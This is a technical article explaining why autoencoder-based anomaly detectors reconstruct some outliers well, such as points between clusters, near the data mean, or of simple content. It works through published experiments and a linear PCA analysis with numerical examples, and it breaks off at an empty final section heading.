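# Outlier reconstruction in autoencoders: why inputs between clusters or near the data mean are reconstructed well

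## Reconstruction error as an anomaly score

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. One half of it, the encoder, maps an input x (a list of n numbers, such as the pixel values of an image) to a code, which is a list of d numbers. The other half, the decoder, maps the code back to a list of n numbers, the reconstruction. The codes lie in a d-dimensional latent space. When d is smaller than n, this space is a bottleneck, because the network has to get by with fewer numbers than the input contains. With f for the whole network, encoder followed by decoder, the reconstruction error of an input is the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction:

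e(x) = ‖x − f(x)‖²

Engineers use this number to find anomalies such as failing machines, network intrusions or abnormal medical scans. They collect nominal data, meaning data from normal operation, and adjust the weights of the network to make the average error on those data small. For N nominal inputs x₁, …, x_N the training loss is

L(f) = (1/N) · [e(x₁) + … + e(x_N)]

After training, the detector flags a new input x as an anomaly if e(x) > τ, where τ is a threshold.

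Methods for choosing τ vary. *Fixing Bias in Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Lipschitz Discriminators* (Tong, Wolf and Krishnaswamy, 2019) describes the common approach of setting τ from a quantile of the scores on the training data. *Statistical Inference for Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection after Representation Learning-based Domain Adaptation* (2025) flags the 5% of inputs with the highest errors. The survey *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) reports that railway monitoring uses both static and adaptive thresholds. Setting τ from a quantile of the nominal errors controls the false-alarm rate, but not how many anomalies score below τ.

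### Where the rule comes from

The idea goes back to the mid-1990s. Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995), in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, presented a classifier that relies on one class of inputs being reconstructed accurately and the other inaccurately. Around the same time, Hanson, Kuhn and Santoso, with colleagues at Siemens Corporate Research, trained an autoencoder on spectra from healthy electric motors and measured a larger reconstruction error on a faulty motor.

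Hawkins, He and colleagues (2002), in *Outlier Detection Using Replicator Neural Networks*, applied the method to large databases. They were apparently unaware of the earlier work, since they believed they were the first to propose this kind of network for outlier detection. They ranked records by mean squared error, which they named the Outlier Factor. Among 567,497 web connections from a network benchmark, the 1% with the largest errors contained all 2,211 intrusions.

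Hawkins and colleagues trained on a sample that contained some of the intrusions. They relied on the intrusions being rare, since common patterns dominate the average error and the network should therefore learn them better. Anomalies in the training data are now called contamination, and they cause difficulties because minimizing the loss then means lowering the error on the very inputs that the detector should flag. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, call training on normal data alone "semi-supervised". The argument below assumes this setting, because if the method can fail there, contamination isn't needed to explain the failure.

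### The missing constraint

Japkowicz spelled out the reasoning in *Supervised Versus Unsupervised Binary-Learning by Feedforward Neural Networks* (2001). If the network generalises to a new instance, the instance belongs to the class it learned; if it fails to generalise, the instance does not. Training supports only the second inference. If a network reconstructs nominal inputs well, including ones it was not trained on, a high error is a decent reason to suspect that an input is anomalous. But a low error shows that an input is nominal only if anomalous inputs get high errors, and successful training does not establish that.

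The reasoning has a gap because every term in L(f) is the error of a nominal input, so nothing in the loss requires other inputs to have a high error. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, which concerns the search for new particles at CERN, the CMS Collaboration (2025) notes that the reasoning behind the rule holds in many applications, but that a low error on the background data is not generally enough for detection. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* that the reconstruction objective does not bound the range of the network's outputs outside the nominal samples.

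Training loss alone does not determine how an autoencoder reconstructs inputs outside the training data. Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the training data are just 0 and 10. A network that returns every input unchanged has zero training loss, and so does one that returns whichever of 0 and 10 is closer. At the input 4, however, the first network has a squared error of 0 and the second has a squared error of 16. Which kind of function training produces depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to produce some functions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

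The copying network is an extreme case, called the identity shortcut, because it reproduces any input, nominal or not. A bottleneck is the usual protection against this. With a smooth decoder, the set of possible outputs (the decoder manifold) has at most d dimensions inside the n-dimensional input space. Since f(x) always lies on this manifold, e(x) is at least the squared distance from x to the manifold, so an input far from the manifold must have a large error.

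This guarantee is limited because the bottleneck restricts the dimension of the decoder manifold but not where it runs. The manifold may pass through regions with no training data, and an input there can be a fixed point, which the autoencoder returns unchanged, with zero error. (A fixed point is an attractor if nearby inputs also move towards it when the autoencoder is applied repeatedly.) Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, show an autoencoder for handwritten digits that fails to reproduce a picture of a shirt, so it is not the identity, but does reproduce a blank image and fragments of digits. If the bottleneck is too narrow, as Yamaç and colleagues point out, the network may drop features that only some nominal groups have, and normal inputs then get high errors.

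A probability density cannot be high over an arbitrarily large region, because it is never negative and must integrate to one over the whole space. The region where it is at least c therefore has a volume of at most 1/c. On a line segment of length 10, for example, a density can be 0.5 or more over a length of at most 2, whereas the reconstruction error can be zero along the entire segment. When a density model is trained by maximum likelihood, raising the probability around the training data lowers it elsewhere. Training an ordinary autoencoder to reconstruct its data does not force the error up elsewhere, so Yoon and colleagues built a normalised autoencoder that turns the error into a density.

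Normalisation alone does not make a good detector, though, because it limits how much of the space can have a high density but not which part. Yoon and colleagues trained two density models, Glow and PixelCNN++, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. When CIFAR-10 photographs were paired at random with photographs of house numbers, the CIFAR-10 photograph had the lower likelihood about 74% of the time under Glow and 93% under PixelCNN++. The lack of a normalisation constraint therefore explains why an autoencoder is free to reconstruct anomalies, but not why the low errors occur in some places rather than others.

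### A definition of outlier reconstruction

Yoon and colleagues gave the phenomenon its name. Let p be the density of the nominal data. An outlier is a point x at which p(x) ≤ ρ, for a chosen level ρ. Outlier reconstruction occurs when there is an input x* such that

p(x*) ≤ ρ and e(x*) < τ

In words, nominal data rarely or never occur at x*, but its error is below the detection threshold.

They concentrate on ρ = 0, for which an outlier is a point outside the support, the region where nominal data can occur. This definition doesn't depend on the coordinates, because no invertible change of coordinates can move a point into or out of the support. Density does depend on them, so with a positive ρ, recording incomes as logarithms can move a point across the level ρ even though the data are the same. The disadvantage of ρ = 0 is that bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters have positive density everywhere,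 so no point counts as an outlier, and examples built from them need a positive ρ.

Taken literally, the definition also implies that practically every working autoencoder reconstructs some outliers. The error of a continuous network is continuous, so if a point on the edge of the support has an error below τ, some points just outside the support do too. The interesting questions are how far the region of low error extends and whether anomalies fall into it.

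The CMS Collaboration's definition also takes into account the anomalies of interest. Let B be the region where nominal data occur, S the region where the anomalies of interest occur, and R the region where the error is below the threshold. The detector misses anomalies in the overlap of S and R. Outlier reconstruction occurs when part of this overlap lies outside B, so that the network reproduces anomalies from a region where it had no training data. This definition depends on the application, since the same network may work for one kind of anomaly but not for another. Ideally, according to the collaboration, the error would rise wherever the density of the training data falls.

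### Four kinds of place

Outliers have low reconstruction error in at least four kinds of places, and we have no reason to expect a single explanation for all of these cases.

- Gaps are regions of low or zero density between clusters of nominal data. Yoon and colleagues found outliers midway between two clusters with smaller errors than some of the nominal points.
- The neighbourhood of the mean is special at least for linear autoencoders, which return the mean exactly.
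- Inputs of simple content, such as an image in a single shade of grey, can have very low errors even when they look nothing like the training data. The CMS Collaboration uses the term "complexity bias" for outliers that are less complex than the training data.
- Points far outside the data can have low errors as well. Bouman and Heskes call this out-of-bounds reconstruction, and warn that an attacker could look for such points on purpose.

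Being between clusters, being near the data mean and being inside the convex hull of the training data are different properties, though one point can have all three. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with non-negative weights that sum to one. For example, if two equally large clusters on a line are centred at −5 and +5 and each reaches 2 units to either side, the mean is 0, which lies in the gap between the clusters and inside the hull.

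If 90% of the data are in the left cluster instead, the mean moves to −4, which is inside that cluster and surrounded by nominal data. The point 0 is still in the gap, but it is now 4 units from the mean. A single round cluster has no gap, and its mean is an ordinary point. When data are spread around a ring, the mean is at the empty centre, well inside the hull, although there are no two clusters for it to lie between.

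The hull is the weakest of the three descriptions. It always contains the mean, but it also contains every training point, so being inside it does not make an input an outlier. Inputs outside the hull can also have a low error. Tong and colleagues mention the all-black image as an easily reconstructed anomaly for MNIST, the standard collection of white handwritten digits on black backgrounds. Every digit contains some white, and so does any weighted average of digits, so the black image lies outside the hull. Interpolation between training points therefore cannot explain its low error.

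Experimenters often use two equal clusters, which put the data mean in the middle of the gap. A low reconstruction error there supports an explanation based on the mean and one based on the gap equally well. Using unequal clusters, or three clusters, can help distinguish these explanations.

### Measuring detection with the AUC

Most comparisons of detectors report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen nominal input, with ties counted as half.

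Suppose three nominal inputs have errors of 1, 2 and 4, and two anomalies have errors of 3 and 5. The anomaly has the higher error in five of the six possible pairs of an anomaly and a nominal input (the exception is 3 against 4), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Now suppose the network learns to reconstruct the second anomaly, and its error drops from 5 to 0.5. That error is lower than all three nominal errors, so the anomaly has the higher error in only two of the six pairs, and the AUC falls to 2/6, or about 0.33.

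Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. A lower AUC is worse than uninformative, because anomalies then tend to look more normal than the normal data. When Yoon and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images of uniform grey, the AUC was 0.006, so the grey image had the smaller error in 994 of 1,000 random pairs. Reversing the score would not solve the problem in general, because the same autoencoder had an AUC of 1.0 against images of random noise, and that AUC would drop to 0.

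Tong and colleagues use the AUC because it requires no choice of τ, but the AUC can be good even when the autoencoder reconstructs an outlier well. Suppose nine anomalies have larger errors than every nominal input and a tenth has a smaller error than every nominal input. The AUC is then 0.9, although any threshold low enough to catch the tenth anomaly also flags all the nominal inputs.

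## What was observed in 2019

Tong and colleagues posted their paper in May 2019 and revised it in July 2020. The numbers below come from the revision. They report two problems with using autoencoders as anomaly detectors. A few anomalies in the training data quickly ruin detection, and even with clean training data, autoencoders tend to reconstruct simple points, particularly those in low-density regions inside the data's convex hull.

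The second complaint conflates three different explanations: interpolation, closeness to the mean and simplicity. The emphasis varies between versions of the paper. The 2020 abstract refers to outliers within the convex hull, while an undated abstract on the site of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, gives the all-black image as an example of a point that is simple to reconstruct although it is not in the training data. The paper's experiments don't support these explanations equally well.

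### Empty regions in two dimensions

In their first experiment, Tong and colleagues trained an autoencoder on points arranged in a ring in the plane, then coloured the plane by reconstruction error. The network reconstructed many points in the middle of the ring well, even though there was no data there. They take this as a sign that autoencoders interpolate too well to detect anomalies. In another two-dimensional example, they found that the error was also a poor guide to density far from the data, where interpolation cannot be the cause.

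The mean of an evenly filled ring is at its centre, so the low error there is equally consistent with explanations based on the mean and on interpolation. A ring with three quarters of its points on the right half would have been more informative, because the mean would be to the right of the centre while the hole stayed in place. The error map would then show whether the region of low error moved with the mean.

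It is also unclear whether this network had to compress its input. The default dense autoencoder in the paper's appendix has a ten-number code. If Tong and colleagues used that width for the ring, the code was wider than the two-dimensional input, and the network could have learned to copy any point near the data. The low error in the hole would then come from the identity shortcut and have little to do with the hole.

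### The black image

In the test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a convolutional autoencoder compresses each image from 784 pixels to a bottleneck of ten numbers. Tong and colleagues trained detectors on images of a single digit, then compared the score of an entirely black image with the scores of about 1,000 test images of that digit. A rank of 1 means the black image scored as more anomalous than every test image of the digit, which Tong and colleagues think a good detector should find. A rank near 0 means it scored as more normal than nearly all of them.

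The black image had a mean rank of 0.067 with the convolutional autoencoder. Its mean rank was 0.059 with a denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore corrupted images, and 0.049 with a robust autoencoder, which is designed to cope with contaminated training data. On average, its reconstruction error was larger than that of only 5 to 7% of the genuine digits.

The paper describes these ranks inconsistently. According to the text, the models were trained on zeros and the black image was compared with test zeros, but according to the table's caption, the ranks are means over all digits. The caption is right, because the averages of the ten per-digit ranks in the appendix match the main table. For zeros alone, the ranks are even lower, at 0.017, 0.001 and 0.023.

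The black image contains no ink, so it lies outside the convex hull of the digits and is not an interpolated point. Tong and colleagues nevertheless present this test as a case of bias towards interpolated points.

Their theoretical argument has the same weakness. They consider a single linear layer that is wider than the number of training examples. Of all the solutions that fit the data, the one with the smallest weights projects every input onto the span of the data, so it reconstructs everything in the span perfectly. The hull is part of the span, so they conclude that autoencoders may be biased towards reconstructing points in the hull. But the span is much larger than the hull, because it contains every weighted sum of the training points, including sums whose coefficients are negative or don't add up to one. It also contains the black image, for which all the coefficients are zero.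 By this argument, the layer should reconstruct the black image perfectly without any interpolation, although the argument's assumptions don't hold for a non-linear network with a code of ten numbers.

Tong and colleagues also describe the black image as close to the mean image, which is a better explanation, but they give no distance. How close it is depends on how much the digits overlap. If m is the mean image, the squared distance from the black image to m is ‖m‖², and the average squared distance from the training images to m is

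average of ‖x‖² − ‖m‖²

If ten training images each have squared length 1 and their strokes never overlap, their mean m is faint, with ‖m‖² = 0.1. The black image is then at a squared distance of 0.1 from the mean, and each training image is at 0.9. If the ten images are identical instead, the mean is that same image, so the black image is at a squared distance of 1 and the training images are at 0. Handwritten copies of one digit fall between these two cases, so whether the black image is unusually close to the mean has to be measured for each digit.

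The black image is also hard for detectors without a decoder. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, gave it a mean rank of 0.695, and only 0.140 for the digit 2. The isolation forest, which scores points by how few random cuts separate them from the rest, gave it 0.312. Part of the difficulty is therefore that the black image is not very far from the digits in pixel space. But all three autoencoders ranked it far lower than these methods did, so something about reconstruction adds to the difficulty.

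The ranks also vary between digits, which is easier to explain by simplicity. With the convolutional autoencoder, the black image's rank was 0.395 among the ones and at most 0.091 among each of the other digits. A one is a single stroke, so ones are probably easy to reconstruct too, which would reduce the black image's advantage. The denoising autoencoder doesn't fit this pattern, because its highest rank for the black image, 0.299, was among the eights.

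### Cars on white backgrounds

The evidence about the mean is more direct for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Tong and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the photographs of cars. The 100 test images with the lowest reconstruction errors were close to the mean car image, whether or not they showed cars. Photographs of cars in bright colours or on white backgrounds are far from the mean and had higher errors.

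Good reconstruction of outliers hurts detection most in classes whose images vary a lot. Tong and colleagues measured each class's spread as the average distance of its images from the class mean. Deer have the smallest spread of the ten classes, and the convolutional autoencoder trained on deer had an AUC of 0.765. Cars have the largest spread, and the autoencoder trained on cars had an AUC of 0.454, slightly worse than chance. The one trained on trucks had an AUC of 0.435. The rank correlation between spread and AUC, calculated from their figures for the ten classes, is about −0.87.

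Here too, closeness to the mean is hard to separate from simplicity. The average of thousands of photographs is a blurred image with muted colours, so photographs near it tend to have low contrast, and low-contrast photographs may be easy to reconstruct wherever the mean is. A red car on a white background, for example, is both far from the mean and high in contrast. Separating the two effects would require a class whose mean image is bright and detailed, or artificial data in which contrast and distance from the mean vary independently.

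### A detector trained on corrupted data

As a remedy, Tong and colleagues dropped reconstruction and trained a network g to give each input an anomaly score directly. Training such a network requires examples of something other than nominal data, so they made some by corrupting the nominal inputs. For the artificial data they added Gaussian noise. For images they cut each picture into patches of 4 × 4 pixels and shuffled the patches. They then trained g to minimise

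mean of g on nominal inputs − mean of g on corrupted inputs + 10 · mean of (‖∇g‖ − 1)²

The first two terms push scores down on nominal data and up on corrupted data. The last term keeps the slope of g close to 1 at points on the straight lines between nominal and corrupted inputs. Its purpose is to make g approximately 1-Lipschitz, which means that the scores of two inputs can differ by no more than the distance between them:

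|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖

Without such a limit, g could widen the difference between the two means by multiplying its scores by a large number. With the limit, the largest possible difference equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two distributions, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. For example, if all the nominal data are at 0 on a line and all the corrupted data are at 3, g can rise by at most 3 between them, and the probability must also move a distance of 3.

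Tong and colleagues prove that an ideal g would give sufficiently distant points higher scores than any nominal input. But the proof applies only to points that the corruption process can produce. Shuffling the patches of a digit can't produce the black image, because it moves the digit's bright pixels without removing any.

The discriminator nevertheless gave the black image a rank of 1.000 for all ten digits, plausibly because g learned to lower the score when strokes appear in their usual places, and the black image has no strokes. The discriminator did less well on the broader comparisons, as the following results from Tong and colleagues show. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over contamination levels from 0 to 10%.

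| Detector | Black image, mean rank | MNIST AUC, clean training data | MNIST AUC, 10% contamination | CIFAR-10 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.067 | 0.965 | 0.832 | 0.604 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.059 | 0.967 | 0.829 | 0.605 |
| Robust autoencoder | 0.049 | 0.957 | 0.832 | 0.592 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.695 | 0.973 | 0.709 | 0.575 |
| Isolation forest | 0.312 | 0.853 | 0.822 | 0.599 |
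| Lipschitz discriminator | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.901 | 0.565 |
| Discriminator plus convolutional autoencoder | not given | 0.981 | 0.912 | 0.635 |

On CIFAR-10, the discriminator did worse on average than the autoencoder it was supposed to improve on. It had a higher AUC than the convolutional autoencoder on cars (0.663 against 0.454) and trucks (0.744 against 0.435), but its AUC on deer was 0.362, so it usually scored other photographs as more normal than deer. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that its bias is the opposite of the autoencoder's, since it does better on the varied classes and worse on the compact ones.

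Their best results came from dividing each of the two scores by its standard deviation on the training data and adding them. The sum did better than either score alone on both datasets, which supports their view that the two detectors make different mistakes. It also means that reconstruction error carried information the discriminator lacked, despite the black image.

### Anomalies in the training data

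The discriminator had a higher AUC than the convolutional autoencoder when the training data were contaminated. Tong and colleagues trained both on one MNIST digit and mixed in images of the other nine, up to 10% of the training set. Without contamination, the autoencoder had the higher AUC, at 0.965 compared with 0.940 for the discriminator. With 1% contamination, the autoencoder's AUC fell to 0.925 and the discriminator's to 0.937. With 10%, they fell to 0.832 and 0.901.

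They blame the squared error. Suppose that early in training 99 nominal inputs each have an error of 1 and a single anomaly has an error of 100. The anomaly then contributes slightly more than half of the total loss, so training pushes the network strongly toward reconstructing it. Hawkins and colleagues had relied on the network neglecting anomalies because they are rare, but a rare anomaly far from everything else can still account for much of the loss.

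Contamination is especially harmful when the anomalies resemble one another, because learning to reconstruct a few of them lowers the error on all of them. Tong and colleagues describe an extreme case where the only possible anomaly is the black image, so a single copy in the training set could bring the error on every anomaly to zero. They found a similar effect in the records of 1.3 million clinic visits by HIV-positive veterans. Each record had ten laboratory values, and they counted visits with very high creatinine, a sign of kidney disease, as anomalies. Adding just 0.3% of such visits to the training data sharply reduced the autoencoders' performance, while the discriminator still performed well with as much as 3%. The default autoencoder has a code of ten numbers, as many as the laboratory values, so a bottleneck probably offered no protection.

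An ideal case shows why anomalies in the training data affect the discriminator less. If the corrupted inputs followed exactly the distribution of the anomalies, replacing a fraction γ of the nominal data with anomalies would multiply the difference between the two means by 1 − γ for every g, so the best g would stay the same. In practice, shuffled digits only approximate other digits. Tong and colleagues chose them because they resemble the test anomalies more closely than noise does, whereas the autoencoder's training used no such information about the anomalies.

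Contamination hurt the local outlier factor more than any of the autoencoders, lowering its score from 0.973 to 0.709, but it barely affected the isolation forest. These results therefore don't show that reconstruction is uniquely fragile. They also don't explain the ring or the black image, because in those experiments the training data gave the network no incentive to reconstruct the outliers.

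### Other reports

Yoon and colleagues cite Tong and colleagues and three other works for the claim that autoencoders reconstruct outliers in a wide range of experiments. The earliest of the three is Lyudchik's *Outlier detection using autoencoders* (2016), a report in CERN's library that proposes a deep autoencoder for separating a core of regular observations from outliers. Zong and colleagues (2018) fitted a mixture model in the latent space, and Gong and colleagues (2019) added a memory to the autoencoder. The citations are evidence that the problem is common, but they do not help to decide between the explanations, because Yoon and colleagues do not sort the cases into outliers in gaps, near the mean and of simple content.

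## The linear case: why the mean is reconstructed exactly

In the 2019 experiments, the outliers with low errors were often both in a gap between clusters and close to the data mean. A linear autoencoder, whose units only compute weighted sums, helps separate these two explanations because its reconstruction error has a short formula that holds for every input.

A linear autoencoder with biases computes

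f(x) = Wx + b

Here W is the decoder's weight matrix multiplied by the encoder's, and b combines the encoder and decoder biases. Every input passes through a code of d numbers, so W has rank at most d, which means its outputs lie in a space of at most d dimensions.

Let μ be the mean of the training data. For any fixed W, the training loss is smallest when the leftovers xᵢ − Wxᵢ − b average to zero, which requires b = μ − Wμ. Substituting this into the first formula gives

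f(x) = μ + W(x − μ)

At x = μ the second term is zero, so f(μ) = μ and the mean has no reconstruction error. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, and Bouman and Heskes both derive that the best biases have the same effect as subtracting the mean from the data.

The argument holds for any W, so a linear autoencoder with useless weights still reconstructs the mean exactly, as long as its biases are optimal for those weights. If an engineer subtracts the mean from the data and starts with all biases at zero, the network reconstructs the mean with zero error before training begins. A perfect reconstruction of the mean is therefore no evidence that the network has learned anything about that part of the input space.

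Training determines W. The outputs of f lie on a flat d-dimensional subspace through μ, and the best reconstruction of a point is its orthogonal projection, the nearest point in that subspace. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from a training point to μ is the sum of a part inside the subspace and a part outside it. Since the total is fixed, minimising the part outside means choosing the subspace that captures the most variance. Its axes are the first d principal components. The first is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

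Bourlard and Kamp (1988) established this connection between autoencoders and principal component analysis (PCA) in *Auto-Association by Multilayer Perceptrons and Singular Value Decomposition*. Baldi and Hornik (1989) proved in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* that the loss has no local minimum worse than the global one in which gradient descent could get stuck. Many pairs of encoder and decoder weights reach the optimum, but they all give the same f, and every other stationary point of the loss is a saddle.

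With P for the projection onto the first d principal directions, the error of the trained network is

e(x) = ‖(I − P)(x − μ)‖²

where I is the identity matrix. In words, the error is the squared distance from x to the subspace. Baldi and Hornik offered this distance as a precise answer to the question of how the network performs on patterns it has never seen. For anomaly detection it is a warning, because the error does not depend at all on where along the subspace an input lies.

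### Near the mean, between the data and far away

Projection can only shorten a vector, so e(x) ≤ ‖x − μ‖². An input close to the mean therefore has a low error for any d, even if the training data contained nothing like it. For the all-black image the bound is ‖μ‖², which would explain a low error if ‖μ‖² is small compared with the reconstruction errors of the digits. The bound is also consistent with Tong and colleagues' finding that the photographs with the lowest errors were close to the mean car image, although their autoencoder was not linear.

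The error is also a convex function of x, because it is the squared length of a linear function of x − μ. For a point in the convex hull that averages the training points with weights w₁, …, w_N,

e(w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N) ≤ w₁e(x₁) + … + w_N e(x_N) ≤ the largest e(xᵢ)

So no point in the convex hull has an error above the largest training error. A detector with its threshold τ set just above that value will never flag a point in the hull, even in regions with no training data. With a lower threshold, a linear detector that accepts two clusters must still accept the space between them, because if two inputs have errors below τ, so does every point on the line segment between them.

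The error of an average is usually well below this bound. When we average k independently drawn nominal points, their leftovers partly cancel, and the expected error is that of a single nominal point divided by k. Averaging two random nominal images, for example, halves the expected error. This holds whether or not the data is clustered, so the reduction comes from averaging rather than from any property of the gaps between clusters.

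Points far from the data can also have zero error. Let u be a unit vector in a retained direction. The point μ + tu lies on the subspace, so its error is zero for every t. If all the training points are within a distance r of the mean, this point is at least t − r from each of them, and t can be arbitrarily large. Bouman and Heskes prove the same result by starting from the edge of the projected data and moving outwards along the subspace, and they credit the idea to Bourlard and Kamp. Their proof assumes clean training data and a network at its global optimum, so neither contamination nor poor training can be the cause of the zero error.

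### An example with two clusters

Suppose the data form two equally large clusters in the plane, centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 in both coordinates. The mean is (0, 0), the horizontal variance is 9 + 0.25 = 9.25, and the vertical variance is 0.25. With a code of one number (d = 1), the network keeps the horizontal coordinate and replaces the vertical coordinate with zero, so a point's error is the square of its vertical coordinate.

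The average nominal error is therefore 0.25. The midpoint (0, 0) is six standard deviations from both cluster centres, where the density is about 30 million times lower than at a centre, but its error is 0. The remote point (30, 0) also has an error of 0. Almost every nominal point has some vertical noise and therefore a larger error, so anomalies at either of these two points would give an AUC of 0. The detector works for the point (0, 2), which has an error of 4. A threshold of 0.96 would flag it, with false alarms on 5% of the nominal data.

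Making the network discard the direction that separates the clusters worsens the problem in the gap. Suppose the vertical noise has a standard deviation of 4 instead of 0.5. The vertical variance is then 16, so the network keeps the vertical coordinate and the error is the square of the horizontal coordinate. The average nominal error rises to 9.25 because the network moves both clusters to the middle, while the midpoint still has an error of 0.

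### Shrinkage towards the mean

In the first version of the example, the midpoint is no better than the cluster centres, since all three have an error of zero. That changes if training leaves the retained direction slightly too short. Suppose the network multiplies each deviation from the mean along this direction by a factor s between 0 and 1. The error is then

e(x) = ‖(I − P)(x − μ)‖² + (1 − s)² ‖P(x − μ)‖²

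With s = 0.9, a point's horizontal distance from the mean shrinks by a tenth. The errors for the two clusters change as follows.

| Input | Error with s = 1 | Error with s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average nominal point | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Cluster centre (3, 0) | 0 | 0.09 |
| Empty midpoint (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Remote point (30, 0) | 0 | 9 |
| Point off the line (0, 2) | 4 | 4 |

Shrinkage solves the problem at the remote point, but it makes the midpoint look more normal than the centre of either cluster. The mean is now the only fixed point, and it is an attractor because each pass through the network brings any other input closer to it. The error is still convex, so the bound for the convex hull still holds.

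Shrinkage also makes it possible to distinguish the effect of being near the mean from the effect of being in the gap. If the left cluster holds 90% of the data and s stays at 0.9, the mean moves to (−2.4, 0). The error is then 0.004 at the centre of the left cluster, 0.058 at the midpoint of the gap and 0.29 at the centre of the right cluster. The error is still lowest at the mean, which is now in the large cluster, and the midpoint of the gap has a lower error than the centre of the small cluster only because it is closer to the mean. If a network trained on such unequal clusters had its lowest error in the middle of the gap, linear shrinkage could not be the reason.

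Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, produces this kind of shrinkage. Kunin and colleagues added λ times the sum of the squared encoder and decoder weights to the total squared error. They proved that at the optimum the network multiplies deviations along the i-th retained direction by

1 − λ/σᵢ²

where σᵢ² is the sum of the squared deviations of all the training points along that direction. If σᵢ² is smaller than λ, the network drops the direction altogether. Because σᵢ² is a sum and not a variance, the effect of a given λ depends on the amount of data. With 1,000 points in the two-cluster example, σ₁² is about 9,250, so λ = 925 gives the factor 0.9. With 10,000 points, the same λ gives 0.99.

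They also trained linear autoencoders on 20-dimensional artificial data, and the measured factors matched the predicted curve for many values of λ. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) derives an expression of the same form for a network in which each code number has its own penalty.

Directions with less variance shrink more, so a single factor of 0.9 is right for one retained direction but not for several. With the penalty from the example, a second retained direction with a variance of 1.85 would have a factor of 0.5. The mean is still reconstructed with zero error because Kunin and colleagues penalise the weights but not the biases. If weight decay also acts on the biases, and the engineer has not subtracted the mean from the data, the penalty generally pulls f(μ) away from μ.

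Denoising has a similar effect. A linear autoencoder trained to remove added noise of variance q multiplies a retained direction of variance v by v/(v + q). This follows from the equivalence that Kunin and colleagues describe between this noise and a penalty on W. In the two-cluster example, noise with a standard deviation of about 1 gives a factor of 0.9.

Early stopping shrinks reconstructions, especially along low-variance directions, because the autoencoder learns those more slowly. Suppose the encoder and decoder start with the same small weight along a direction with variance v, and let s be the factor by which the autoencoder scales inputs along it. Under gradient descent with small steps, s grows at a rate proportional to v·s·(1 − s), so it rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches 1. If two directions start at s = 0.01 and one has half the variance of the other,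 the lower-variance direction has reached only 0.23 when the other reaches 0.9. Stopping then leaves the reconstruction too short along both. If the data are centred and the biases start at zero, full-batch gradient descent never changes the biases, so the mean has zero error at every step.

In *The Importance of Suppressing Complete Reconstruction in Autoencoders for Unsupervised Outlier Detection*, Shen and Yang (2022) recommend shrinkage to catch remote outliers. They observe that detectors miss outliers along directions that the autoencoder recovers well. They calculate how much each direction should shrink to make the error proportional to the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the mean in standard deviations along each principal direction.

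Their analysis assumes Gaussian data, which is densest at the mean, so a low error there is correct. With two equal clusters, however, the mean is the midpoint between them, and its Mahalanobis distance is also zero. The same correction would therefore score the midpoint as the most normal input, even though it is in the emptiest part of the gap.

### Several groups, and the space they span

Nominal data can form groups other than clusters. Yamaç and colleagues analyse the case where each group fills its own subspace and all the subspaces pass through a common origin, so the nominal data lie in the union of the subspaces. The join is the smallest single subspace that contains this union, and the meet consists of the directions that all groups share.

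Suppose one group lies on the first axis of three-dimensional space and another on the second axis. If a linear map returns (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0) unchanged, it must also return their sum (5, 5, 0) unchanged, since a linear map sends a sum of inputs to the sum of their outputs. The same is true of every point in the plane of the two axes. This plane is called the join, and almost none of its points are nominal. A linear autoencoder that preserves every group must therefore also preserve everything the groups span, which Yamaç and colleagues call join blindness. If all the anomalies lie in the join, every input has an error of zero and the AUC is 0.5.

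Like the span in Tong and colleagues' argument, the join includes points outside the convex hull. For example, if neither group extends more than 5 units from the origin, the point (5, 5, 0) is outside the hull and 5 units from the nearest nominal point. Such points don't have to be near the mean either.

A narrower bottleneck leads to the opposite failure, which Yamaç and colleagues call meet preference. Suppose there are ten equally common groups. Every group varies along one shared direction with variance 1 and along a direction of its own with variance 4. Only a tenth of the data varies along any one group's own direction, so that direction's variance over the whole dataset is 4/10 = 0.4. The shared direction still has variance 1, so a network with d = 1 keeps that one. A nominal input that lies 2 units, or one standard deviation, along its group's own direction then has an error of 4.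 The preference for shared directions strengthens as the number of groups grows. The proof requires the groups' own directions to be at right angles to each other.

No choice of d avoids both failures in this example. With d = 11, the network preserves all ten groups, but it also reproduces any mixture of their separate features. With d between 2 and 10, it keeps the shared direction and only some of the others, so it reconstructs some groups well and the rest poorly.

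Yamaç and colleagues tested this geometry on a toy dataset with two nominal subspaces that span a plane. A linear autoencoder with d = 2 had an average error (here the unsquared distance) of 0.143 on nominal test points and 0.136 on anomalies, with an AUC of 0.456. With d = 1, both averages were about 1.4 and the AUC was 0.422. Since the two subspaces share no direction, the d = 1 result shows the damage from too little capacity but not a preference for shared directions.

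Their general argument treats the error as the distance from an input to the nearest possible output. This is correct for a linear autoencoder at its unpenalised optimum but not with shrinkage, where the cluster centre (3, 0) has an error of 0.09 even though it lies on the line of possible outputs.

### Where the linear argument stops

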